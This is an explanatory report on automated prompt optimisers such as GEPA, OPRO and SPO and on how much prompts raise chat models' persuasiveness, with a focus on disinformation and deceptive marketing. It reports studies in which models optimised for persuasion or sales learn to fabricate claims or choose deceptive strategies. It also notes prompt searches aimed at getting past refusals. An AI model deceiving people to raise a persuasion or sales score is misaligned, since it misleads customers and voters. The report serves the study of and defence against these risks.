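# Automated prompt optimisation in disinformation and deceptive marketing: risks and safeguards

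## What is automated prompt optimisation, and why might it help deceivers?

Automated prompt optimisation uses a program to write the instructions for a chat model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A person doing this by hand writes an instruction, reads the answer, changes a few words and tries again until the answer looks good enough. The program instead tests many wordings on a set of examples, scores the outputs and keeps the wording that scores highest.

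Firebase's *Boost accuracy with the prompt optimizer* (2026) has an example of both. A marketing employee at Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, used to write the YouTube descriptions for its videos. A developer tried giving the job to a chat model, with a few lines of instruction asking for a compelling description with chapters, hashtags and a list of products. The results varied too much to use. The developer then gave Google's optimiser 45 old scripts, along with the descriptions people had written for them, and ran it for about four hours at a cost of "a couple hundred dollars". The resulting instruction is several hundred words long. It limits the hashtags to between two and four and forbids chatty openings. It also includes a rule few people would think to write by hand, which has the model work out the chapter times from word counts, assuming presenters speak 150 words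 a minute.

A chat model's *prompt* is the written instructions and context it receives before it answers. A *prompt optimiser* is a program that proposes new prompts, scores the outputs they produce and keeps the better prompts. It improves the prompt of a *target model* without changing that model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds). A language model called the *optimiser model* writes the candidate prompts, and the same model can be both optimiser and target.

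The result depends on the *score*, the number or preference that the optimiser tries to raise. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* offers ready-made scores for fluency, safety and "groundedness" (whether an answer keeps to the text supplied). Users can also program their own score, provided that a higher number means a better result. The tool can work with as few as five sample prompts, though Google recommends 50 to 100. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, the guide to a similar tool, warns that the tool's effectiveness "depends on the quality of your graders".

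A score can measure clicks, sales or changes of opinion as well as accuracy. Collecting these numbers from real people is slow, so researchers often use language models instead. A *judge model* is a language model that grades or compares outputs, and a *simulated audience* is a set of language models told to react as customers, voters or readers would.

The optimisation procedure works the same way whatever the score measures. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) defines the goal as finding the prompt p with the lowest risk R(p), where R(p) is the average of ℓ(ŷ, y) over the task, ŷ is the model's output, y is the correct output and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the lowest risk is the highest accuracy. If the penalty instead applies when a customer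 does not buy, the search runs exactly as before, but the formula no longer includes the correct answer, y.

### Why commercial models matter

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models by letting customers send text and receive replies, without showing them the model's weights. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) separates optimisers that need a model's internal gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output, from "black-box" optimisers, which only need to send text and read the reply. Only the black-box kind can be used on closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini.

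The main alternative to changing the prompt is *post-training*, which changes a model's weights after its initial training. OpenAI is withdrawing the version of this that it sold to customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers who can no longer train a model can still change its prompt. OpenAI also scheduled the version of its own optimiser that learns from a customer's data to shut down on 30 November 2026, but customers can use black-box optimisers from other developers. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, ran independently developed optimisers on an OpenAI model with a budget of at most $50 per round.

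None of this stops a determined person from retraining a model whose weights anyone can download, as El and Zou (2025) did with two models in *Moloch's Bargain*. Prompt optimisers matter most to people who want a commercial model's quality, or who have neither the skill nor the hardware to train a model, and that includes many businesses. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), on customer-service systems, describes prompt text as a parameter that a search adjusts to maximise "a target metric". Customer retention and sales volume are obvious metrics for companies with such systems. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, expect companies to train their systems for both, and note that the systems could learn deceptive strategies as a result.

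### Persuasion, error and deceit

Most persuasion is legitimate, and there is nothing wrong with using a prompt to make a charity appeal more moving. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. They admit that the boundaries between these categories are unclear. An argument built from carefully selected facts falls somewhere between rational persuasion and manipulation, and people often disagree about what is false.

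*Disinformation* is false or misleading content that somebody spreads with intent to deceive. The intent belongs to the person or organisation behind the content, so the definition works whether or not a language model can intend anything. If a chat model gets a date wrong and a reader repeats it in good faith, the reader has made an honest error rather than spread disinformation. Jones and Bergen similarly distinguish incidental falsehoods from what they call strategic deception. In strategic deception, a system produces falsehoods selectively in response to instructions or rewards, and an optimiser's score is one such reward.

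*Deceptive marketing* consists of commercial claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects a purchase. The legal test is more exact. An advertisement that promises you will love a pair of headphones is persuasion, but one that claims a 40-hour battery life when the specification lists 20 is deceptive, even if nobody at the company decided to lie.

Researchers often measure *fabrication*, which is narrower, because they can check it. A fabrication is a factual claim that the material given to the model does not support, even if the claim turns out to be true. Firebase's optimised prompt mildly encourages fabrication. When a script mentions a resource without giving its web address, the prompt tells the model to infer the most relevant official one. The model may well infer correctly, but the script does not support the link, and the developer's original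 prompt did not ask for links.

### The worry as a chain of four claims

The case for concern runs as follows.

1. The prompt affects how persuasive a chat model's text is.
2. Automated search finds better prompts than people do.
3. A score for persuasion does not reward truth, so the search can favour prompts that lead to false claims.
4. Cheaper and more persuasive text increases harm.

Any of the four can fail, and each needs its own test. The failure of one does not always rule out harm. Even if prompts made no difference to persuasion, an optimiser might save a propagandist labour, and the lower cost could do harm by itself.

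Testing whether prompts affect persuasion requires experiments on people. These usually measure the *persuasive effect*, which is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people exposed to a message and a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) assigned prompts to conversations at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in people's attitudes to the prompt rather than to the topic or the sort of person talking. The claim that prompts affect persuasion would fail if they changed a model's tone but did not change people's opinions.

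The idea that automated search writes better prompts than people do has a longer but mixed record. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search problem, in which a program may find solutions that people miss by trial and error. In an early, favourable result, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested a Google model on school maths problems. It got 71.8% right with the well-known hand-written phrase "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which their optimiser found. It got only 58.8% right with a longer phrase that meant much the same, so intuition about wording is a poor guide.

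Later comparisons are less favourable to optimisers. Câmara and colleagues tested prompts for a system that reads documents and writes research reports, with a judge model grading the reports from 0 to 1. Prompts that experts had refined for more than a year scored 0.667. Starting from one-line prompts that scored 0.513, the best family of optimisers reached between 0.685 and 0.705, while another reached only 0.654. OpenAI's tool reached 0.583 from the one-line prompts and did not improve on the experts' prompts. The study used 50 test questions and no significance tests, so the best optimisers' lead over the experts could be noise, but their larger gain over the one-line prompts is much less likely to be.

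Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, found that automated optimisation brought no gain over simple prompts. Across six sets of reasoning and fact-checking questions, a plain hand-written instruction averaged 74.5%, and the optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%. They built their own version of a published optimiser, limited it to three rounds and had a small model revise its own prompts, so a better optimiser might have done more. But *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* also found only limited improvements from three optimisers on two large models, and the benefit was smaller for larger models.

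These tests suggest that an optimiser is good at improving poor prompts but does not reliably improve good ones, so it would help an amateur more than a professional propagandist. However, the tests all scored answers or reports for quality, not persuasiveness, and an optimiser could do better or worse at persuasion.

The persuasion score in the formula above leaves out truth, but falsehood does not necessarily win, since honest arguments persuade too. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence and another model as the juror. They rewarded the prosecutor only for shifting the juror's belief towards conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Fabrications per game more than quadrupled. Logical argument was also associated with larger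 shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication. Some of the fabrications were also mistakes, in that the models did not recognise their own claims as unsupported.

El and Zou found a smaller effect in sales. They trained two models on the choices of simulated customers, and in one model misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches, a relative increase of 14%. When they did the same with social media posts, disinformation more than doubled in one model and fell in the other.

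Both of these teams changed the models' weights. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, searched over prompts instead, which makes their work the closer analogy. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge model had not read. The search kept prompts that won debates, whether or not their side was right. In an example run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection. But the judge was also right more often when the prompts were more persuasive. One plausible reason is that each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose a false claim, a safeguard that readers of advertisements usually lack.

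The step from better text to greater harm is the most speculative. Jones and Bergen point out that language models produce text quickly and cheaply, which could enlarge existing influence campaigns and draw in new actors. But they also point out that advertisers and governments have long refined persuasion, and models may add little to the best human messages. If every side uses models, the effects may cancel out.

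### Who is doing the deceiving

The chain applies to two different kinds of operator. The first is the propagandist or fraudster who wants people to believe something false and chooses the score accordingly. Jones and Bergen call this misuse. Among the papers that introduce prompt optimisers, *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) lists disinformation as a possible harmful use of its method, and *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) warns of malicious users more generally.

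The other operator is a business that sets its optimiser to increase sales and gets false claims it never asked for. Jones and Bergen class such unintended harm as misalignment. El and Zou explicitly instructed their models to stay truthful, but misrepresentation still rose. Germani and Spitale (2026) note in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that a prompt can be highly effective at what its user wants and still produce text that misrepresents the evidence.

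Users can also cause a separate problem, outside the chain, by searching for prompts that get a model to write text it would otherwise refuse to write.

The propagandist and the business may use the same optimiser, the same target model and nearly the same score, but they would respond differently on learning that the winning prompt produces falsehoods. A business with something to lose could add a measure such as Google's groundedness score, and accept fewer sales if necessary. The propagandist would have no reason to do so, because the falsehoods are what they want to produce.

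## How does a prompt optimiser work?

A prompt optimiser looks for the wording that earns a chat model the highest average score on a set of example tasks. Suppose there are n examples, x₁ to xₙ. For each one, the target model receives the prompt p together with the example and produces an output, M(xᵢ, p). A scoring function s gives that output a number between 0 and 1, usually with the help of some extra information mᵢ, such as the correct answer or a list of points that a good answer should cover. The optimiser tries to find the p that maximises

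S(p) = (1/n) × Σ s(M(xᵢ, p), mᵢ)

where the sum runs over all n examples. This is the risk formula from the previous section turned round, with a score to raise instead of a penalty to lower.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget to the problem by allowing the optimiser at most B trial runs, or rollouts. A rollout consists of running the system on one example and scoring the result. The optimiser cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different 50-word sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. Optimisers therefore have a language model write the candidate prompts, since it mostly writes instructions that make sense.

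The search then goes round a loop.

1. *Propose.* The optimiser model writes one or more new prompts.
2. *Run.* The target model uses each prompt on some of the examples.
3. *Score.* A program, a judge model or a person rates the outputs.
4. *Select.* The optimiser keeps the better prompts and drops the rest.
5. *Repeat.* The surviving prompts, often with their scores or some comments, go back to the optimiser model, until the budget runs out.

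A prompt can do well on the examples by luck or by fitting their quirks. Careful researchers therefore use one set of examples to learn from, a second to choose between prompts, and a third, kept out of the search, for the final test.

### How the optimiser writes the next prompt

Optimisers differ mostly in what the optimiser model sees before it writes, and in which prompts survive.

The simplest method is to generate many prompts and rank them. APE, from 2023, uses a language model to write a batch of candidate instructions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and generates variations on them. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a version with a pool of 50 prompts, keeping the top tenth in each of three rounds and refilling the pool with variants. The optimiser model never received the target model's answers to individual questions.

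OPRO, the method Yang and colleagues used to find "Take a deep breath", gives the optimiser model more information by supplying earlier prompts with their scores. The model can then look for a pattern in what has worked. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, OPRO wrote ten prompts in each of ten rounds. But a score carries little information. If a prompt gets 62%, the optimiser model has to guess what is wrong with it.

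ProTeGi, also from 2023, deals with this by using written criticism. Engineers training a model's weights calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. Words have no such gradient, so ProTeGi uses the criticism instead. It runs the prompt on a small batch of examples, has a language model write down what was wrong with the answers, and then edits the prompt to fix those faults. It keeps working on several of the best prompts at once, in case the leading one stops improving. TextGrad extends the idea to systems in which several models pass work to each other, sending the criticism back from the final output to the earlier steps.

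Other optimisers borrow from evolution. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder keep a population of prompts, have a language model alter them, and use the higher-scoring ones to produce the next generation. Reedi and colleagues evolved their debate prompts in much the same way. The alterations can be quite random, because selection separates good changes from bad.

More sophisticated optimisers do not clearly outperform simpler ones. Xiang and colleagues tested five earlier optimisers on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o mini as the target model. OPRO had the highest average, at 66.6, while APE scored 64.8, Promptbreeder 64.5 and TextGrad 63.9. The best hand-written prompt scored 65.0. But Agrawal and colleagues found that TextGrad raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 6.11 points on a different set of tasks, slightly more than the main rival they set out to beat did. Each team also found that its own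 new optimiser did best. Some of this surely reflects real progress, but the ranking evidently depends on the tasks, the settings and who runs the test.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with evolutionary search. It starts with a pool of one prompt and divides the training examples into a learning set and a selection set. In each round it takes a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few examples from the learning set. It keeps the full transcripts, which include the target model's reasoning, any searches it made, and any text the scorer produced, such as the error message from a program that failed to run. The optimiser model reads the transcripts, tries to work out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.

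GEPA next runs the new prompt on the same handful of examples. If the new prompt does no better than the old one, GEPA discards it after only these few trial runs. Otherwise, GEPA tests it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

The resulting prompts read like notes from someone experienced at the job. In one task, the system searched for documents in two stages, and the original prompt for the second stage was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rewording the original question. In its example, the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the system should search for the region.

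The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA chooses which prompt to work on next. GEPA records which prompts score best on each selection example. A prompt with a mediocre average remains a candidate if it beats the others on even one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. GEPA then picks a candidate at random, favouring those that lead on more examples, so a prompt that leads on six is three times as likely to be picked as one that leads on two. A search that always picked the prompt with the best average would tend to keep refining one idea. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection methods on four tasks, with the rest of the program unchanged. GEPA's method raised the score by 12.44 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.05 for working only on the prompt with the best average and 5.11 for carrying the top four forward.

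They also compared GEPA with two established alternatives, GRPO and MIPROv2. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and so of post-training. It runs the model several times on the same task and adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring outputs more likely. MIPROv2, then a leading prompt optimiser, searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt. The table gives average scores across six tasks, covering maths, document search, fact verification, following instructions and protecting private information.

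| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO (changes the weights) | 48.91 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about six points on Qwen3 8B, a small, freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on every task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. This example is slightly favourable to GEPA, because GRPO had made the model slightly worse at the task and GEPA had improved it by less than two points. On the 2025 AIME, an American school maths competition, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems.

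GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 is more consistent, holding on all six tasks with both models. But the original prompts were simple, like the single line in the search task, so these gains don't show that GEPA would beat an expert.

For persuasion, GEPA's small number of trial runs may matter more than its higher scores. A computer that can check the answers can handle 24,000 runs, but if a person has to read and react to something for each score, that many runs would require a very large survey. GEPA matched GRPO's best result on the selection examples after 243 to 1,179 runs, depending on the task, and recruiting that many people online is quite feasible. The comparison is imperfect because people's reactions are much noisier than a check against the right answer.

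Agrawal and colleagues also took prompts that GEPA had optimised entirely on Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged. The average score rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 when GEPA worked on GPT-4.1 Mini directly and 5.64 for MIPROv2. Someone could therefore do the whole search on their own computer and take only the finished prompt to a commercial service, and the company running the service would have no record of the search.

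The second experiment reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at maths. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly. The prompt GEPA chose mixed irrelevant trivia into the instructions, and the model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most of the failures, the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving an answer.

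### Newer optimisers

Much of the work since then has gone into using the budget better. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) starts from a weakness in GEPA, which shuffles its training examples and takes the next few, whether or not they relate to the current prompt's faults. In the paper's tests, filling each batch with examples that the prompt gets wrong improved the early prompts but did not reliably improve the final ones, because a rewrite that fixes three hard cases can easily spoil others that were fine before.

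AdaGEPA changes less of each batch, replacing at most one of the three examples with one that matches a known weakness. It chooses the replacement using scores the program has already stored, so the choice needs no extra model calls. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model and GPT-5.1 as the optimiser model, and found that AdaGEPA had higher average selection scores than GEPA on six sets of tasks for the same number of trial runs. In their first study, on tracking what a customer wants during a conversation, AdaGEPA with half the budget beat GEPA with the full budget, even on new conversations.

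Several other 2026 systems hand more of the process to the optimiser. In ReASearch, an AI agent chooses which prompts to revise, which examples to test them on, how much to spend and when to stop. RLMOpt and OEO also let the optimiser control the search. Learning to Self-Evolve trains the model that edits the prompts, rewarding it when its edits improve results on examples it has not seen. With the earlier tools, people had to make most of these decisions in advance, and they still have to supply the score in every case.

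### What if there is no correct answer?

A task such as "write an advertisement for this kettle" has no correct answer for a program to check the result against, so the score has to come from a person's opinion or a model's imitation of one. Saying which of two advertisements is better is often easier than giving either a mark out of ten, and several optimisers rely on such comparisons.

Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO) uses a judge model to compare outputs in pairs. It starts with a basic prompt and three sample questions, without answers. In each round, the optimiser model reads the best prompt so far and the outputs it produced, then writes a new prompt. The target model answers the three questions with the new prompt, and the judge model compares the new set of answers with the old set four times to reduce the effect of chance and bias. If the new answers win, the new prompt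 replaces the old one. Each round takes eight model calls in total.

Xiang and colleagues first tested SPO on questions with correct answers, which they hid from the optimiser. It averaged 66.9, almost the same as OPRO's 66.6 with access to the answers. In one ten-round run, on puzzles about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, the new prompts won five rounds and lost five. The final prompt told the model to track its position after every step. In one example, the model then began using coordinates, which the prompt never mentioned. A prompt can therefore cause behaviour it does not ask for, so anyone checking an optimised prompt for problems would also need to check its outputs.

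The results are harder to interpret for open-ended writing. SPO's prompts won most comparisons, but GPT-4o mini did the judging during the search and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, did it afterwards. The two related models probably rate writing similarly, so the prompts may have improved the writing or may just have produced the kind of writing that both models rate highly.

The paper includes a small advertising demonstration that started with a one-sentence prompt asking for compelling copy. The sample tasks were headlines for a sustainable fashion brand, social media advertisements for a resort in the Maldives, and email subject lines for a Black Friday technology sale. After ten rounds, the prompt had grown to a paragraph, with instructions to consider the audience's demographics and psychology, current trends and what competitors were doing, and to offer at least three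 versions with reasons. A subject line that had begun "BLACK FRIDAY ALERT" became "Unlock the Future: Up to 50% Off Top Tech Deals".

Xiang and colleagues consider the new lines more compelling, and perhaps they are, but they did not test them on customers. The request did not mention any discount, so "up to 50% off" is a fabrication. It appears in the outputs from both the original and optimised prompts, so ten rounds of optimisation did not remove it. This is hardly surprising, since the researchers had left the space for requirements blank. In a companion example for social media, the original prompt produced a post offering free coffee to the first ten people to reply, which nobody had authorised, but the optimised prompt produced a harmless joke about needing coffee in the morning. One example of each is not enough to show a trend. Neither setup instructed the judge model to consider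 whether the offer existed.

*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* describes a method for learning from people. It assumes that each prompt x has a hidden quality u(x), which nobody can observe directly. People see two outputs, one from each of two prompts, and choose the one they prefer. The probability that they choose the output from prompt x₁ over the one from x₂ is

P(x₁ beats x₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x₁) − u(x₂)))

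If the prompts are equally good, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when the first is better by one unit and to 95% when it is better by three. The formula allows for people being inconsistent and for the same prompt producing better text on some occasions than others.

A language model first writes a long list of possible prompts. A small neural network then learns to predict each prompt's quality from the choices made so far between pairs of prompts. For each new comparison, the program selects the prompt with the highest predicted quality and a second prompt whose predicted quality is also high but uncertain. This keeps the search from settling on one prompt too early. The program retrains the network after each choice and finally recommends the tested prompt with the highest predicted quality.

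In one experiment, the program had to find an instruction that would make a model name the larger of two animals. Its first choice, which told the model to pick the second animal in each pair, was right 30% of the time. After 120 comparisons it had found an instruction to pick the larger animal, which was always right. The researchers simulated the preferences in all their experiments rather than collecting them from people, here by using each prompt's actual accuracy as its hidden quality. When they made the simulated preferences very noisy, the method lost its advantage and performed about as well as the others.

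Noise is likely to be a serious problem when optimising prompts for persuasion. If people prefer the output of the better prompt 73% of the time, about 20 comparisons are enough to distinguish that preference from a coin toss (taking two standard errors as the threshold). If they prefer it only 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500. A method that shares information between similar prompts can work with fewer, but an optimiser that relies on real people will still struggle to find small improvements. A simulated audience can provide as many comparisons as needed, though its answers may not resemble those of real customers.

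Human graders can also explain their ratings in writing, and Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use these explanations. A focus group's complaint that an advertisement "sounds desperate" would give the optimiser model more information than a low score.

### A worked example: product descriptions

For example, a shop might want useful, honest product descriptions. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) It picks 30 products, and the target model writes a description of each from its specification sheet. A judge model rates every description from 0 to 10 on how well it tells customers what they need to know, and gives a zero to any that contains a claim not on the sheet.

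In each round, the optimiser model writes ten prompts, and the target model uses each prompt to describe all 30 products. Five rounds therefore require 50 calls to write prompts, 1,500 (10 × 30 × 5) to write descriptions and another 1,500 for the judge model to rate them. These 3,050 calls would cost less than a dollar in total at the September 2026 list price of GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's *Changelog*, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 300 of output per call.

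In the first round, several descriptions of one product, a kettle, leave out its capacity, and others say that it boils in under a minute, which is not on the sheet. The best prompt averages 5.8. The optimiser model receives the ratings and the judge's comments, then writes new prompts that tell the target model to begin with the capacity and leave out any figure that is not on the sheet. The best of these averages 7.4. Later rounds bring smaller gains because the remaining faults are less common and harder to describe in an instruction.

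The shop shouldn't rely on the final score, because it may partly reflect luck. Suppose that all 50 prompts were equally good, and that individual ratings varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each prompt's average over 30 products would then have a standard error of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points, and the highest of the 50 averages would typically be about 0.8 points above that prompt's true quality. To find out how good the winning prompt is, the shop should test it on products that weren't used in the search. Testing it on another 30 products would take 60 more calls.

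The optimiser could also save calls by screening prompts first, as GEPA does. Suppose it compared each new prompt with the one it was meant to improve on, using three products, and gave the full test only to new prompts that did better. If half of the 50 new prompts passed, the shop would need 50 × 6 + 25 × 30 = 1,050 descriptions instead of 1,500.

The shop could instead replace the judge with simulated shoppers and count how many say they would buy the kettle. A kettle that boils in under a minute sounds appealing, and the shoppers have no specification sheet to check the claim against. The prompts that led to this false claim in the first round might now be the ones that survive.

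### Commercial tools

Companies use the name "prompt optimiser" for two different kinds of product. One kind only rewrites a prompt. OpenAI's chat interface, for example, takes a customer's prompt and returns a version revised "according to current best practices". It doesn't need examples or scores, so it can't measure whether the new prompt sells more of a product than the old one. It can make a vague instruction clearer, which may be all that many customers want.

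The other kind uses data, as Google's optimiser did with Firebase's old scripts and descriptions. OpenAI's data-backed version leaves more of the work to the customer. OpenAI asks for at least three examples with the model's responses, each rated by a person or an automatic grader, and recommends adding detailed written criticism. The tool uses these to write a new prompt. To repeat the process, the customer generates new responses, has them rated and runs the optimiser again. OpenAI also advises customers to review the result by hand, because a new prompt can do worse than the original on particular inputs.

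OpenAI scheduled this second tool to close on 30 November. The tool is part of Evals, a platform for testing prompts and models, and on 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the whole platform. From 31 October, existing customers could view their Evals data but not change it. On 1 December, Gonzales (2026) advised developers in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* on what to move first. The closure notice does not cover the chat interface that only rewrites prompts.

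OpenAI has not cited misuse or safety as a reason for the closure. It recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source program that runs on their own computers, and its migration guide describes this as a more flexible and portable way of working (OpenAI, 2026). The guide explains how to test prompts with Promptfoo but offers no replacement for the tool that rewrote them. GEPA, whose code is public, can do that rewriting.

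## How much more persuasive can a prompt make a chat model?

In the largest experiment so far, the best of eight prompts made chat models 27% more persuasive than a plain request to be persuasive (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, so the 27% measures the effect of different instructions, and an automatic search might or might not find a better one. When another team gave the best prompt to newer models, two of them became much less persuasive.

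### Eight prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The studies included 42,357 different people, some of whom were counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chat model that argued for one side, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The studies covered 707 positions and 19 models, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

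The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each of the other seven added a strategy from research on persuasion.

| Prompt | What it tells the model to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
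| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the British Parliament | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. (The gap is 2.26 here and 2.29 in the table because the researchers averaged the two comparisons across studies separately.) The basic prompt achieved almost four fifths of the best prompt's effect. Most of the persuasion came from a capable model arguing with someone for nine minutes, so a propagandist who knew nothing about prompts would still have achieved most of the effect.

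A sophisticated prompt could also make a model less persuasive. Deep canvassing has worked well for human campaigners, but a model prompted to use it persuaded people less than a model given a one-sentence instruction. The researchers point out that the strategy itself may not be at fault. For example, people may respond less when a chatbot asks about their views because they find it less empathetic than a person.

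The information prompt came first in three of the four sets of conversations. In the first set, which covered only ten positions, the debate prompt came out ahead, beating the basic prompt by 1.97 points compared with 1.41 for the information prompt. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Why did information work?

In the third study, the information prompt raised the average number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation from 4.3 with the basic prompt to 21.8. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

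The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. In the same study, the norms prompt led to 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was 0.91 points less persuasive. Many of those claims were presumably about how many other people agreed, so the kind of claim probably matters too. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

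### Prompts compared with other methods

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | +3.60 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| A second model picks the best reply, freely downloadable models | +2.32 |
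| A second model picks the best reply, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, freely downloadable models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

The paper's headline gain from post-training is 51%, compared with 27% for prompting. The 51% matches the result for a small Llama model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points without any change to its weights. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to pick from at least 12 replies that the Llama model wrote at each turn. This is quite close to what a prompt optimiser does, except that it scores and selects replies instead of prompts. The researchers also changed the models' weights by training them on about 9,000 successful conversations, but found no significant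 gain in persuasiveness.

In the third study, which tested only commercial models, the information prompt added 2.81 points, compared with 0.80 for picking replies. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so there is less difference to choose between.

The choice of model mattered even more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's training of the newer version. Customers can choose that version even though they can't repeat the training themselves. Larger models were more persuasive overall, but the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models alone.

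Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave the model each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in the later studies also their age, politics and other details, but no version added more than one point. This somewhat eases the fear, common since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that political messages will exploit each voter's profile.

The prompts were tested in conversations, but most advertising and propaganda isn't a conversation. A 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. A message that short has no room for 20 claims, so the information prompt may well add less to it than to a conversation.

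### Accuracy

The extra claims were less reliable. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted any score above 50 as accurate. Its ratings of 198 sampled messages correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The main figures did not change between the July 2025 preprint and the version that *Science* accepted.

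The number of inaccurate claims rose faster than their share of all claims, because GPT-4o also made more claims overall. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the others, which works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

The evidence mostly suggests that the falsehoods were not what made the messages persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, and persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. The p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to +0.3, so the instruction to fabricate brought little or no benefit. However, this is a weak test of whether false claims persuade, because their share rose only slightly. In a separate analysis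 of all the conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

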